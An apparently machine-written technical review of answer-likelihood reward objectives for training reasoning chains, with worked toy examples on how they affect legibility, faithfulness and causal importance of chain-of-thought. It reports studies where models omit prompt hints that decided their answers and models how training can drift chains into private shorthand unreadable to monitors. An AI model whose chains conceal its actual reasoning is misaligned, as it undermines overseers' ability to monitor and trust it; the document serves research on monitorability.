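# Answer-likelihood training and the readability and faithfulness of reasoning chains

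## Reasoning chains, answer likelihood and what an explanation must do

A reasoning chain is the text that a language model writes after a question and before its answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, a rationale or a reasoning trace. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model typically writes a chain that uses Pythagoras's theorem to find the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three sides. It then answers 30 cm. Models solve many mathematical and logical problems more accurately when they write a reasoning chain.

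People also read the chains to find out why a model answered as it did. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought. They estimate that 217 of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical ones, support a central claim by treating the chain as an account of the model's actual reasoning.

One family of training methods rewards a model for any reasoning chain that makes the correct answer more probable. These answer-likelihood objectives need only questions with known answers, not example chains or a judge to score the chains. Chains produced this way may not stay readable or show what led the model to its answer.

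### How a model assigns probabilities, and how training changes them

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To write text, a program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. If "the" has probability 0.77 after "all" is added, then "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A model can therefore score text that it did not write. If a program gives it a question, a reasoning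 chain and the known answer, the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens is the probability the model assigns to that answer after that question and chain.

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, of which a large model has billions or more. Pretraining sets these parameters by having the model repeatedly predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. This also teaches the model to answer questions with almost no additional training, because in ordinary text answers are probable continuations of questions.

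Supervised fine-tuning continues the same exercise on a smaller set of chosen examples. A developer supplies a question and a good response, and training raises the probability of each token of that response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a per-token update toward specific features of text. Teaching chains this way is expensive because someone has to write them out. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, also suspect that it takes far more information to specify how a person phrases an argument than to specify the argument itself, so much of what a model learns by imitation may be style. This partly helps people who read the chains, because imitating human chains pulls the model directly toward human phrasing.

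In reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own responses instead of imitating a supplied one. A scoring rule gives each response a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Lambert contrasts this with imitation, which trains the model to reproduce a particular text, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on which whole responses are better or worse. In mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program tests only the answer, but the reward makes the entire response, including the reasoning chain, more or less probable.

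### The chain as an unobserved variable

Write x for the question, y for the correct or recorded answer in the training data (the reference answer), and z for the chain. The data contain pairs of x and y. They contain no z. Statisticians call a quantity latent when it figures in their model of the data but the data do not record it, and Phan and colleagues accordingly treat z as an "unobserved latent rationale". Nothing about the chain is hidden in any other sense: once the model has written it, anyone can look at it. (The field also speaks of "latent reasoning" for models that reason in internal vectors instead of text, which is a different matter.)

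Since the data do not fix the chain, the probability of the answer given the question is an average over every chain the model might write:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

This is the marginal likelihood. The factor p(z|x) is the prior over chains, the probability of each chain before the answer is known. The factor p(y|x,z) is the probability of the reference answer after that chain. Usually one network supplies both, in two roles: as writer it produces the chain, and as reader it answers from it. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over chains, the probability of each chain once the answer is known:

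p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / p(y|x)

A toy case makes the formulas concrete. Suppose a model could write only three chains for the triangle question, with these invented probabilities:

| Chain | Prior | Probability of "30 cm" after it | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The third side is 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30." | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.480 | 0.82 |
| "5 + 12 = 17." | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
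| "This is a well-known triangle." | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.17 |

The products sum to a marginal likelihood of 0.586. Knowing the answer makes the chain that forgets the third side very unlikely. The remark about a well-known triangle contains no reasoning, yet it keeps most of its prior probability because the model still gives the right answer half the time after writing it. The posterior depends only on a chain's prior probability and how well the chain predicts the answer, not on how well it explains the answer.

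The sum runs over every possible string of tokens, so in practice nobody can compute it exactly. Drawing chains from the posterior is hard too. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a story that opens "The cat was hungry" and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry. "She ate a mouse" would fit in the middle, and a model can easily compute the probability of the completed story. But the model generates text from left to right, and it can't easily compute the probability of each next token in the middle given a fixed ending.

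Training methods differ mainly in how they get around this. What they approximate is simple enough to state. Phan and colleagues take the case in which a program reads the answer mechanically off the end of the chain, so that p(y|x,z) is either 0 or 1. The direction in which to adjust the parameters is then

∇ log p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x,y) ∇ log p(z|x)

The term ∇ log p(z|x) is the update that supervised fine-tuning would make if z were a given example. The whole expression therefore amounts to supervised fine-tuning on chains from the posterior. The model imitates those of its own chains that led to the answer, and no person needs to have written or read them. If the reader is the network being trained, the sum also includes ∇ log p(y|x,z), so training can change how the model responds to a chain as well as which chains it writes.

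### Four properties that readers run together

People who say that a chain "shows the model's reasoning" may mean any of several things, and the triangle question is enough to distinguish them.

Legibility is how well a person, or a model standing in for one, can follow the chain. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score it from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language for the person asking) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A confused chain, or one that has little to do with the final answer, can still earn a 4. An illegible chain might read: "Legs 5, 12. Marble 13. Lantern: 30." If the model uses "marble" to mean the third side and "lantern" to mean adding up, this chain carries out the same steps as the ordinary derivation, but a stranger cannot follow it.

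Emmons and colleagues allow for this by grading separately whether the chain contains all the necessary steps. An illegible chain can get full marks on that measure if an expert who decodes it finds every step. Another model graded the chains that five leading models of 2025 produced on hard questions they had answered correctly, and legibility averaged above 97% of the maximum. Whatever mix of objectives those developers used evidently did not normally produce illegible chains. The mildest real example of illegibility is DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes switched to Chinese regardless of the question's language.

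Faithfulness is how accurately the chain reports what led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Suppose the question comes with a mistaken note that the sides add up to 32 cm, and the model writes, "The third side is 13 cm. Together the sides make 32 cm." Barez and colleagues construct almost this case. Every sentence is readable, but the chain never mentions the note, which decided the answer. An attentive reader could catch the wrong sum here, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people generally cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, since every explanation simplifies and will therefore always have some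 counterexample.

Readable but unfaithful chains are easy to produce in real models. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues added a suggested answer to the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Critics have replied that tests of this kind can overstate the problem. The figures also describe finished models, so they show that a gap between readability and faithfulness exists, but not which training objective caused it.

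Causal importance is how much the model's answer changes when someone cuts or alters its chain. A chain can look flawless and still lack it. For example, a model might write "5² + 12² = 169, so the third side is 13, and the sides make 30" when the 5-12-13 triangle appeared so often in its pretraining data that it would answer 30 regardless. Deleting the chain, or changing the 13 to a 16, would then leave the answer the same. Reading the chain would not reveal this. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls the property necessity and points out that testing for it requires perturbing the chain and watching the answer.

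Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran a similar test. They restarted a model's response many times from each step of its chain to estimate the probability that it would reach its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps of self-checking read almost alike, but proposing to recheck the coordinates of a point raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%, while proposing to recheck the problem setup left it unchanged. Language models judging from the text alone picked out the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed.

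A chain is sufficient if the answer can be recovered from it alone. "Find the missing side, then add all three" is not sufficient, because a reader who has not seen the question has no numbers to add. The model might still depend on that sentence, if it would otherwise leave out the third side. In experiments with correctness rewards, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, describe chains that an outsider can check but the model does not use, as well as chains that the model uses but that are too vague or incomplete to check. They note that their test of sufficiency is lenient, since a chain that omits steps can still point clearly to an answer.

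How these properties relate depends partly on how they are defined. A model that retrieved an answer from memory might write, "I remember this triangle; its perimeter is 30." This chain is a true report, but deleting it would not change the answer. It is therefore unfaithful by the standard of Barez and colleagues, who require the conclusion to depend on the stated steps. They also require that each step matter, that no critical cause be omitted, and that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning. The chain is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, an accurate reflection of the process behind the answer, which is better suited to a question about what chains report. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures of faithfulness gave diverging results on the same data. A finding that a training method "improves faithfulness" therefore means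 little without knowing which test was used.

### What the objective leaves out

An answer-likelihood objective depends on the chain only through the probability of the answer. If each word of a plain-English chain were replaced with a private synonym that the model reads the same way, p(y|x,z) would not change. The chain that copied 32 from the note could also include a sentence saying so. If the dataset's recorded answer happens to be 32 and the model would answer 32 anyway, that sentence would not improve the objective. The formula has no term for readability or faithfulness, so if trained chains have these properties, they must come from something else.

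The prior over chains, p(z|x), is the most obvious thing that might keep them readable, since a pretrained model starts out writing more or less as people do and rarely produces chains it considers improbable. But training also changes this prior. The hopeful argument for faithfulness is that when a model cannot solve a problem without writing out its work, raising the answer's probability should require a chain that carries out some of that work. Emmons and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they restrict their test to hard tasks. It is a decent argument for the chain's causal importance, but it gives much less reason to expect that the words will keep the meanings people attach to them. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects studies in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning text and still answered accurately.

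Phan and colleagues, who give the clearest account of the latent-variable treatment, measured whether their trained model answered correctly. They say they did not formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning in the chains, and they warn that many users may take the mere existence of a rationale as evidence that the answer is true.

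## What answer-likelihood objectives reward

Answer-likelihood objectives grew out of a cruder procedure, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022 as the self-taught reasoner, or STaR. A model writes chains, and a program keeps those that end in the right answer. For questions the model gets wrong, it writes another chain with the right answer in view. Supervised fine-tuning on the kept chains makes similar chains more probable, and the cycle repeats. Phan and colleagues interpret STaR as an approximate way to raise the marginal likelihood p(y|x). They consider the approximation biased, because difficult questions get too little weight when the chains written with the answer in view also fail.

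Their own method stores one chain for each question. At each step the current model writes a new chain, which replaces the stored one if it leads to the right answer. The model then trains on the stored chain if that chain is correct. A question that the model solves one time in fifty can therefore contribute to every pass through the data, although its stored chain changes only about once in fifty attempts. A refinement also uses the failed attempts, by making those chains less probable. On grade-school mathematics and a set of hard reasoning tasks, this typically improved accuracy more than STaR did.

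Both methods apply a yes-or-no test to the answer. Newer methods instead use the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, so they also work when no program can check answers.

### The log-probability reward and its gradient

The model writes a chain z, and the training program stops it just before the answer, pastes in the reference answer y and runs the model once over the result to read off the probability of each answer token. The log-probability reward is the sum of their logarithms, log p(y|x,z). Averaged over the chains that the model might write, this gives the objective

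J = Σ_z p(z|x) log p(y|x,z)

J is an average of logarithms, so it can never exceed the logarithm of the average, which is the log marginal likelihood. For the three triangle chains, J is −1.33, while the marginal likelihood is 0.586, whose logarithm is −0.53. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, show that the gap equals the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the prior over chains and the posterior. The gap is zero only if the reference answer is equally probable after every chain the model might write. Most of the gap here comes from "5 + 12 = 17", because that chain makes the answer very improbable and the logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero.

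To see what training does with this reward, differentiate J with respect to the model's parameters. Both factors in the sum depend on them, so the product rule gives

∇J = Σ_z ∇p(z|x) log p(y|x,z) + Σ_z p(z|x) ∇log p(y|x,z)

Because ∇p equals p ∇log p, both sums are averages over chains that the model writes. With E_z for that average,

∇J = E_z [ log p(y|x,z) ∇log p(z|x) + ∇log p(y|x,z) ]

The chain term, which contains ∇log p(z|x), is reinforcement learning. This gradient is the direction that makes the chain more probable, and the reward sets the size and sign of the step. Because the reward is a log-probability, it is never positive, so used directly it would push down the probability of every sampled chain, though less for good chains. Implementations therefore subtract a baseline, usually the average reward of the other chains written for the same question, so that chains above the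 baseline become more probable. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the gradient on average, because chain probabilities sum to 1 and ∇log p(z|x) therefore averages to zero.

The remaining part, ∇log p(y|x,z), is the answer term, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It raises the probability of the reference answer after whatever chain the model wrote. This trains the model to predict the answer from the chain, and can change how it interprets the chain's words.

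Like the objective itself, neither term measures whether the steps are readable or true. An absurd line in an otherwise sound derivation becomes more probable along with the rest. Even "This is a well-known triangle" receives a reward of log 0.50, or −0.69, which is better than the average of −1.33, so training makes the remark more probable. Tang and colleagues' other additions put little pressure on the wording. They penalise responses that omit the phrase announcing the final answer, and they apply a very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) for moving away from the starting model.

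### Without the logarithm, the reward is expected correctness

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the plain probability p(y|x,z) as the reward, in a method that they call VeriFree. It has a close connection with the usual correctness reward. Suppose the model samples an answer a after its chain and receives 1 if a is exactly the string y, and 0 otherwise. Its average reward for that chain is

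Σ_a p(a|x,z) · 1[a = y] = p(y|x,z)

because every term except a = y is zero. The probability reward is therefore the correctness reward averaged over the answers that the model might have given. Averaging over chains as well gives the marginal likelihood itself. The two rewards have the same expected gradient,

E_z [ p(y|x,z) ( ∇log p(z|x) + ∇log p(y|x,z) ) ]

and the probability reward gives a less noisy estimate of it, since luck in sampling the answer no longer plays a part.

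The results are also close in practice. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, without any KL penalty, and compared them with models whose reward came from a separate verifier model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the models trained with the probability reward scored 46.9%, 63.5% and 67.2%, compared with 47.0%, 63.0% and 65.9% for those trained with the verifier.

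This equivalence matters because much of the evidence on readability and faithfulness comes from training on correctness rewards. If a correctness reward damages chains in some setting, the probability reward should push the model the same way, since its expected update is the same. But the equivalence requires that only one answer string count as right, whereas a checker for mathematics may accept both 8/5 and 1.6. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reward errors, notes that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to their training data, accuracy improved only slightly, so the condition may not matter much for short mathematical answers. The equality also stops being exact when an algorithm divides each reward by the spread of rewards within a group, or when training includes an extra reward for correct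 formatting, as many correctness-reward runs do.

The evidence transfers less directly to the log-probability reward. Tang and colleagues point out that taking the logarithm of the marginal likelihood does not change which model is best, but this assumes a model that could get everything right. A real model has to improve on some questions before others, and the logarithm changes which improvements count most. If a better chain raises the probability of the reference answer from 0.001 to 0.01, the log-probability reward rises by 2.3 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and the probability reward by 0.009. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gains are 0.59 nats and 0.4. The first improvement is therefore worth about four times as much as the second under the log-probability reward, but about one forty-fourth as much under the probability reward.

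The difference is extreme for long answers. If a model gives each token of a 200-token proof a probability of 0.9, the whole proof has a probability of less than one in a billion. The probability reward is then practically zero for every chain, but its logarithm, about −21, still distinguishes better chains from worse ones.

The logarithm also changes the answer term. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a chain that ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the reference answer is 6. The log-probability reward still trains the model at full weight to answer 6 after that chain, whereas the probability reward multiplies the same update by the probability of 6, which is presumably small. They suspect, but did not test, that the full-weight update promotes poor reasoning by teaching the model to give an answer that differs from the one in its chain.

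A short calculation supports at least the premise. For a one-token answer with probability p, the answer term in the log-probability reward pushes up the answer's logit, the raw score from which the model computes p, with a strength of 1 − p. After "5 + 12 = 17", p is 0.02 and the push toward "30" is 0.98. After the correct derivation, the push is only 0.04. Under the probability reward, the strength is p(1 − p), or about 0.02 and 0.04 for the same two chains. The log-probability reward therefore trains the reader most strongly on the chains that support the answer least.

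### Averaging over tokens, ranking chains and pooling groups

Yu, Ji and colleagues designed their reward for answers too long for the plain probability. Their method, *RLPR* (2025), averages the probabilities of the individual answer tokens instead of multiplying them:

R = (1/|y|) Σ_t p(y_t | x, z, y_<t)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and y_<t stands for the answer tokens before token t. Suppose one chain gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The product is five times as large for the second chain, but the mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. One unexpected synonym in the reference answer therefore has little effect on the mean. The drawback is that one decisive word, such as "not", also has little effect if the answer is long.

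Yu, Ji and colleagues then subtract the reference answer's score without a chain, and set negative results to zero. The reward is then the improvement from the chain, so a chain that makes the answer less probable scores the same as one that has no effect. On TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.4% with the full method and 52.7% without the subtraction. Replacing the mean with the likelihood of the whole answer reduced accuracy to 33.5%.

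Their gradient reinforces the model's whole response, including the answer the model gave, in proportion to the reward computed on the reference answer. It has no term that trains the model directly on the reference answer, which avoids the apples problem in its original form. But a good chain followed by a wrong answer can still receive a high reward, and training then reinforces the wrong answer too.

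To validate the mean-token reward, *Checking the Checkers* measures how often different rewards rank a response that people labeled correct above one they labeled incorrect. On general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a verifier model 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The mean-token reward scored about 0.90. Because people judged whether responses were correct, the test supports the reward as a measure of right answers but is not evidence that the reasoning chains were sound.

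*NOVER* (2025) starts from perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gives each token a probability of one half, in the geometric mean, and lower is better. The method also divides by a factor that grows with the length of the chain:

P = exp( −log p(y|x,z) / (|y| · N) ), with N = max(1, 1 + log |z|)

The factor can favor a longer chain that hasn't helped the answer more. If the average log-probability of the answer tokens is −1 in both cases, a 10-token chain gets a P of 1.35 and a 1,000-token chain gets 1.13, where lower is better. A separate reward works against this by giving a chain credit for every other chain in its group that is both longer and worse on P.

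Training rewards a chain based on how its P ranks among the chains for the same question, rather than on P itself. Depending on the task, either only the top chain gets a reward or every chain gets one based on its rank. Ranking removes much of the difference between probabilities and log-probabilities, since taking a logarithm doesn't change the order. It also discards the size of the differences between chains, so even if all eight chains for a question are useless, one still ranks first.

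Tang and colleagues keep the logarithm but take it after averaging. Their method, JEPO, has the model write n chains for a question and computes

log [ (1/n) Σ_i p(y|x,z_i) ]

With n = 1, this is the log-probability reward. As n grows, its expected value rises toward log p(y|x), the objective in the latent-variable view. Each chain's credit is the group's score minus the score of the other chains alone.

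Moving the logarithm changes which chains training favours. The table gives each triangle chain's credit relative to the average over all three. A positive number means training makes the chain more probable. The last column is the limit for very large n, up to a constant factor. Only the signs and proportions within a column are comparable.

| Chain | Log-probability reward | Probability reward | Log of the group mean |
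|---|---|---|---|
| "The third side is 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30." | +1.29 | +0.37 | +0.64 |
| "5 + 12 = 17." | −2.58 | −0.57 | −0.97 |
| "This is a well-known triangle." | +0.64 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

The log-probability reward encourages the empty remark, because a mediocre chain like this one still scores far higher than a disastrous one. The probability reward and the large-group form of JEPO both discourage it. The gradient of log p(y|x) is the gradient of p(y|x) divided by p(y|x), so within one question these two objectives push the model in the same direction, and the logarithm only gives harder questions more weight. Evidence from correctness rewards should therefore transfer better to JEPO than to the log-probability reward, although Tang and colleagues mostly use groups of four, which are some way from the large-group limit.

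Pooling also resolves much of the objection about the apples. The answer term in the group form weights each chain by its share of the group's total probability, so if a group contained each triangle chain once, "5 + 12 = 17" would get about 1% of the weight. Tang and colleagues also found that the best weight for the entire answer term tended to be between 0 and 0.01 for short answers and about 1 for longer ones. The objection therefore applies most to the single-chain form with full weight on the answer term.

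Zhou and colleagues say that latent-variable methods of this kind consistently do worse than training with a verifier. But Tang and colleagues found that the four-chain form did about as well on held-out problems as a correctness reward, and better than the single-chain form. They used Llama 3.1 models on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### Accuracy and perplexity compared

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained the same models with most of these rewards. They used two instruction-tuned models of about 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), with 32 chains per question. Each cell below gives three figures, averaged over two runs: greedy accuracy, where the model always takes the most probable next token; sampled accuracy, where it draws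 tokens according to their probabilities; and the perplexity of the reference answer.

| Model and data | Correctness reward | Log-probability reward | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7% / 41.4% / 13.9 | 43.3% / 34.7% / 2.2 | 44.2% / 41.4% / 7.1 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9% / 55.4% / 8.3 | 56.8% / 44.2% / 1.6 | 56.5% / 53.3% / 5.9 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6% / 28.5% / 16.9 | 32.4% / 18.0% / 2.3 | 31.8% / 28.5% / 10.3 |
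| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3% / 38.6% / 34.9 | 37.9% / 25.8% / 1.8 | 38.7% / 36.8% / 15.3 |

Models trained with the different rewards score similarly on greedy answers. Only Llama on DeepScaleR shows a gap of more than two points, and most of the differences are too small to mean much with two runs. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, the log-probability reward scored slightly lower than the correctness reward, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that every likelihood-based variant beat the correctness reward.

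Sampling answers instead of decoding greedily lowers scores by 9 to 14 points with the log-probability reward, by 2 to 3 points with the probability reward, and hardly at all with the correctness reward. In runs with four chains per question, JEPO scored 4 to 6 points higher than the plain log-probability reward on sampled answers but had no consistent advantage on greedy ones.

Ranking the rewards by perplexity reverses the order. The log-probability reward does far better than the others, as expected, because it trains almost exactly this quantity. However, low perplexity does not imply correct answers. Fine-tuning Llama on the MATH answers with no chain gave a perplexity of 2.6, much better than the correctness reward's 13.9, but a greedy accuracy of only 14.4%. On long proofs, where no checker exists, the log-probability reward reduced Llama's perplexity from 3.62 to 3.04 (with much shorter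 chains). The probability reward left it at 3.62, as expected when answer probabilities are close to zero.

The log-probability reward can produce better perplexity than other rewards but less accurate sampled answers, as a simple example shows. Suppose that after chains of a certain kind the right answer is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model cannot tell which. The log-probability reward is highest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. Greedy answers are then right 60% of the time, but sampled answers only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). The probability and correctness rewards are highest when the model always answers A. Both greedy and sampled answers are then right 60% of the time, but the model gives the reference answer a probability of zero whenever it is B. Kwiatkowski and colleagues similarly say that models trained on log-probabilities avoid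 being confidently wrong.

This hedging could also affect how well a chain explains the answer. A model that still gives B some probability after a chain that plainly concludes A will sometimes answer B, which the chain doesn't explain. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared answers with the reference, not with each chain's conclusion, so their figures don't show how much of the loss in sampled accuracy comes from answers that contradict their chains.

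## Why chains start readable and how repeated training can change that

Chains start readable because a model learns its prior over chains, p(z|x), from human text in pretraining. Training on answers reweights that prior. The simplest version multiplies each chain's prior probability by p(y|x,z)/p(y|x), which gives the posterior. A plain chain and a cryptic one that predict the answer equally well get the same multiplier, so the plain chain is more probable under the posterior only if it was more probable under the prior.

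### How far one round of reweighting can move the chains

Since p(y|x,z) is at most 1, the multiplier is at most 1/p(y|x) for a single chain or any set of chains. If a model gives the reference answer half the time and one in a thousand of its chains is unreadable, then at most one in 500 is unreadable after reweighting.

The same fact limits the KL divergence between posterior and prior:

KL(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ_z p(z|x,y) log [ p(z|x,y) / p(z|x) ]
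= Σ_z p(z|x,y) log p(y|x,z) − log p(y|x)
≤ −log p(y|x)

The second line substitutes Bayes' rule, and the third drops a sum that is never positive. If the answer already had a probability of 0.9, the distribution over chains can shift by at most 0.11 nats. The limit is 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 nats at 0.001.

One round therefore changes little on questions that the model mostly gets right. The bound on this change is loosest on hard questions, and objectives that use a logarithm also give those questions the most weight. Chains could drift more there, but they won't necessarily, because the rare chains that make a hard problem's answer probable may well be careful derivations in plain English.

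Whether training stops after one round depends on the method. Hu and colleagues train a sampler to draw chains from the posterior of a fixed language model, so the target doesn't change. They also describe an expectation-maximization loop, which draws chains from the posterior and then fine-tunes the language model on them. STaR is a rough version of this loop. If the fine-tuning reproduced the distribution of those chains exactly, the posterior would become the next prior, and the next pass would reweight it again.

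### Four chains, reweighted many times

Suppose a model can write four chains for a question: a sound derivation, a readable but unsound argument, a terse private shorthand, and vague filler. The reader stays fixed, so the probability it assigns to the reference answer after a given chain is the same in every round of training. Each round uses the previous round's posterior over chains as its prior.

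| Chain | Answer probability | Prior | 1 round | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, readable | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.562 | 0.746 | 0.738 | 0.674 | 0.426 | 0.021 |
| Unsound, readable | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.187 | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.225 | 0.142 | 0.007 |
| Private shorthand | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.102 | 0.432 | 0.972 |
| Vague filler | 0.20 | 0.599 | 0.249 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
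| *Overall p(y given x)* | | 0.481 | 0.726 | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.939 | 0.987 |

The first round is mostly an improvement. The sound chain's share nearly doubles as the filler's shrinks, and the distribution moves by 0.25 nats, well below the limit of 0.73. The shorthand's share grows by almost the largest factor possible, but it is still only one chain in 500.

After k rounds, the probability of a chain is proportional to p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)^k. Each round multiplies the odds of the shorthand against the sound chain by the ratio of their answer likelihoods, 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The sound chain starts 300 times as probable, so the shorthand overtakes it once 1.1^k exceeds 300, at about round 60. Between rounds 5 and 40, the probability of the right answer rises only from 0.900 to 0.909, while the shorthand's share grows about 25-fold. Someone watching only accuracy would think training had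 plateaued.

So a small advantage is enough to make chains unreadable, given enough rounds. Terse chains could plausibly have such an advantage, because in the untrained models that Kwiatkowski and colleagues examined, the reference answer tended to have a higher log-probability after shorter chains than after longer chains for the same question.

The number of rounds depends heavily on how improbable the shorthand was at first. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the priors divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the answer probabilities. A private code would probably have a prior far below 0.001. If it used 100 odd words, each 150 times less probable than the plain word it replaced, it would start about 500 nats behind, and the same advantage would need more than 5,000 rounds. In practice the model would never write such a chain, so training could not reinforce it. Drift is more plausible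 through small abbreviations that are each only slightly less probable than the plain wording and each make the answer slightly more likely. DeepSeek-R1's switches into Chinese may be a mild case of drift, though they could have other causes.

The unsound chain keeps exactly one third of the sound chain's probability in every column. The two chains predict the answer equally well, so more rounds of training would not change that ratio.

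Hu and colleagues demonstrated this inertia in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They asked it for random integers between 0 and 100, and its choices were far from uniform. They used reinforcement learning to reward every valid integer equally. Most outputs became valid, but the distribution stayed highly skewed because equal rewards do not, on average, favor one valid number over another. When they trained the model to match a uniform distribution, its KL divergence from that distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. This worked because they could specify the distribution they wanted. For reasoning chains, their method targets the posterior, which preserves the ratio of sound to unsound chains.

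This argument has a limit because a model uses the same parameters for every question. Recalling a memorized total works for the 5-12-13 triangle but fails for an unfamiliar one, so training on many triangles should discourage such recall. The unsound reasoning that remains is the kind that predicts answers as well as sound reasoning does across the training data.

### Where a KL penalty stops the drift

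With the log-probability reward and a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from a fixed starting model, p₀, training looks for the distribution over chains, q, that maximizes

E_q[ log p(y|x,z) ] − β KL(q ‖ p₀)

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns this into

β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*), where q*(z) = p₀(z|x) · p(y|x,z)^(1/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in q* sum to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best q is q*.

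This optimum is the ordinary posterior at β = 1 and the result of k rounds of reweighting at β = 1/k. The columns for 20 and 100 rounds in the table above therefore also give the KL-penalized optima at β = 0.05 and β = 0.01. The shorthand becomes more probable than the sound chain when β falls below about 0.017.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, with a KL penalty, the optimum for any reward r is proportional to p₀ · exp(r/β). They interpret this as a prior updated on evidence from the reward. Setting β = 1 counts the reference answer as evidence once, while β = 0.001 counts it as if it had been observed 1,000 times. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, which here is the shorthand. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even with good exploration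 and a reward that captured people's preferences perfectly.

The probability reward gives nearly the same result. With the reader still fixed, its optimum is proportional to p₀ · exp(p(y|x,z)/β), and the crossover comes at a β of about 0.016. The results are close because differences in probability and in log-probability are almost equal when the probabilities are near 1.

Researchers use much smaller weights. Kwiatkowski and colleagues set β to 0.001 in their mathematics runs, about one seventeenth of the crossover value, and Tang and colleagues used the same coefficient. In the example, the shorthand's log-probability reward is 0.095 higher than the sound chain's, but its lower prior adds a penalty of only 0.001 × 5.7, or 0.0057. At the optimum, the shorthand would be about 10^39 times as probable as the sound chain. The penalty would still block the 100-word private code, whose extra penalty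 of 0.5 exceeds its gain in reward. A weight of 0.001 can therefore prevent a wholesale change of language and still permit abbreviations that incur little penalty.

These comparisons are rough, because the effect of the KL weight β depends on the scale of the reward. In their correctness-reward runs, Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave 100 for a right answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the correct format and 0 for an unparsable one. Right answers therefore earned 90 more than correctly formatted wrong ones, so a β of 0.001 was equivalent to about 0.00001 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

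Other algorithms rescale rewards automatically. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If fifteen chains in a group score 0.90 and one scores 0.99, this division turns the gap of 0.09 into about 4. A small advantage for one unusual chain then has a large effect relative to the penalty.

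Real training also stops well short of the optimum. With 32 chains per question and a prior of 0.001, only about 3% of groups would contain the shorthand early in training, and each update changes the model only slightly. The formula for q* gives the optimum that training approaches if it continues long enough, but it doesn't predict how readable a model will be after a particular run.

### When the reward is simply right or wrong

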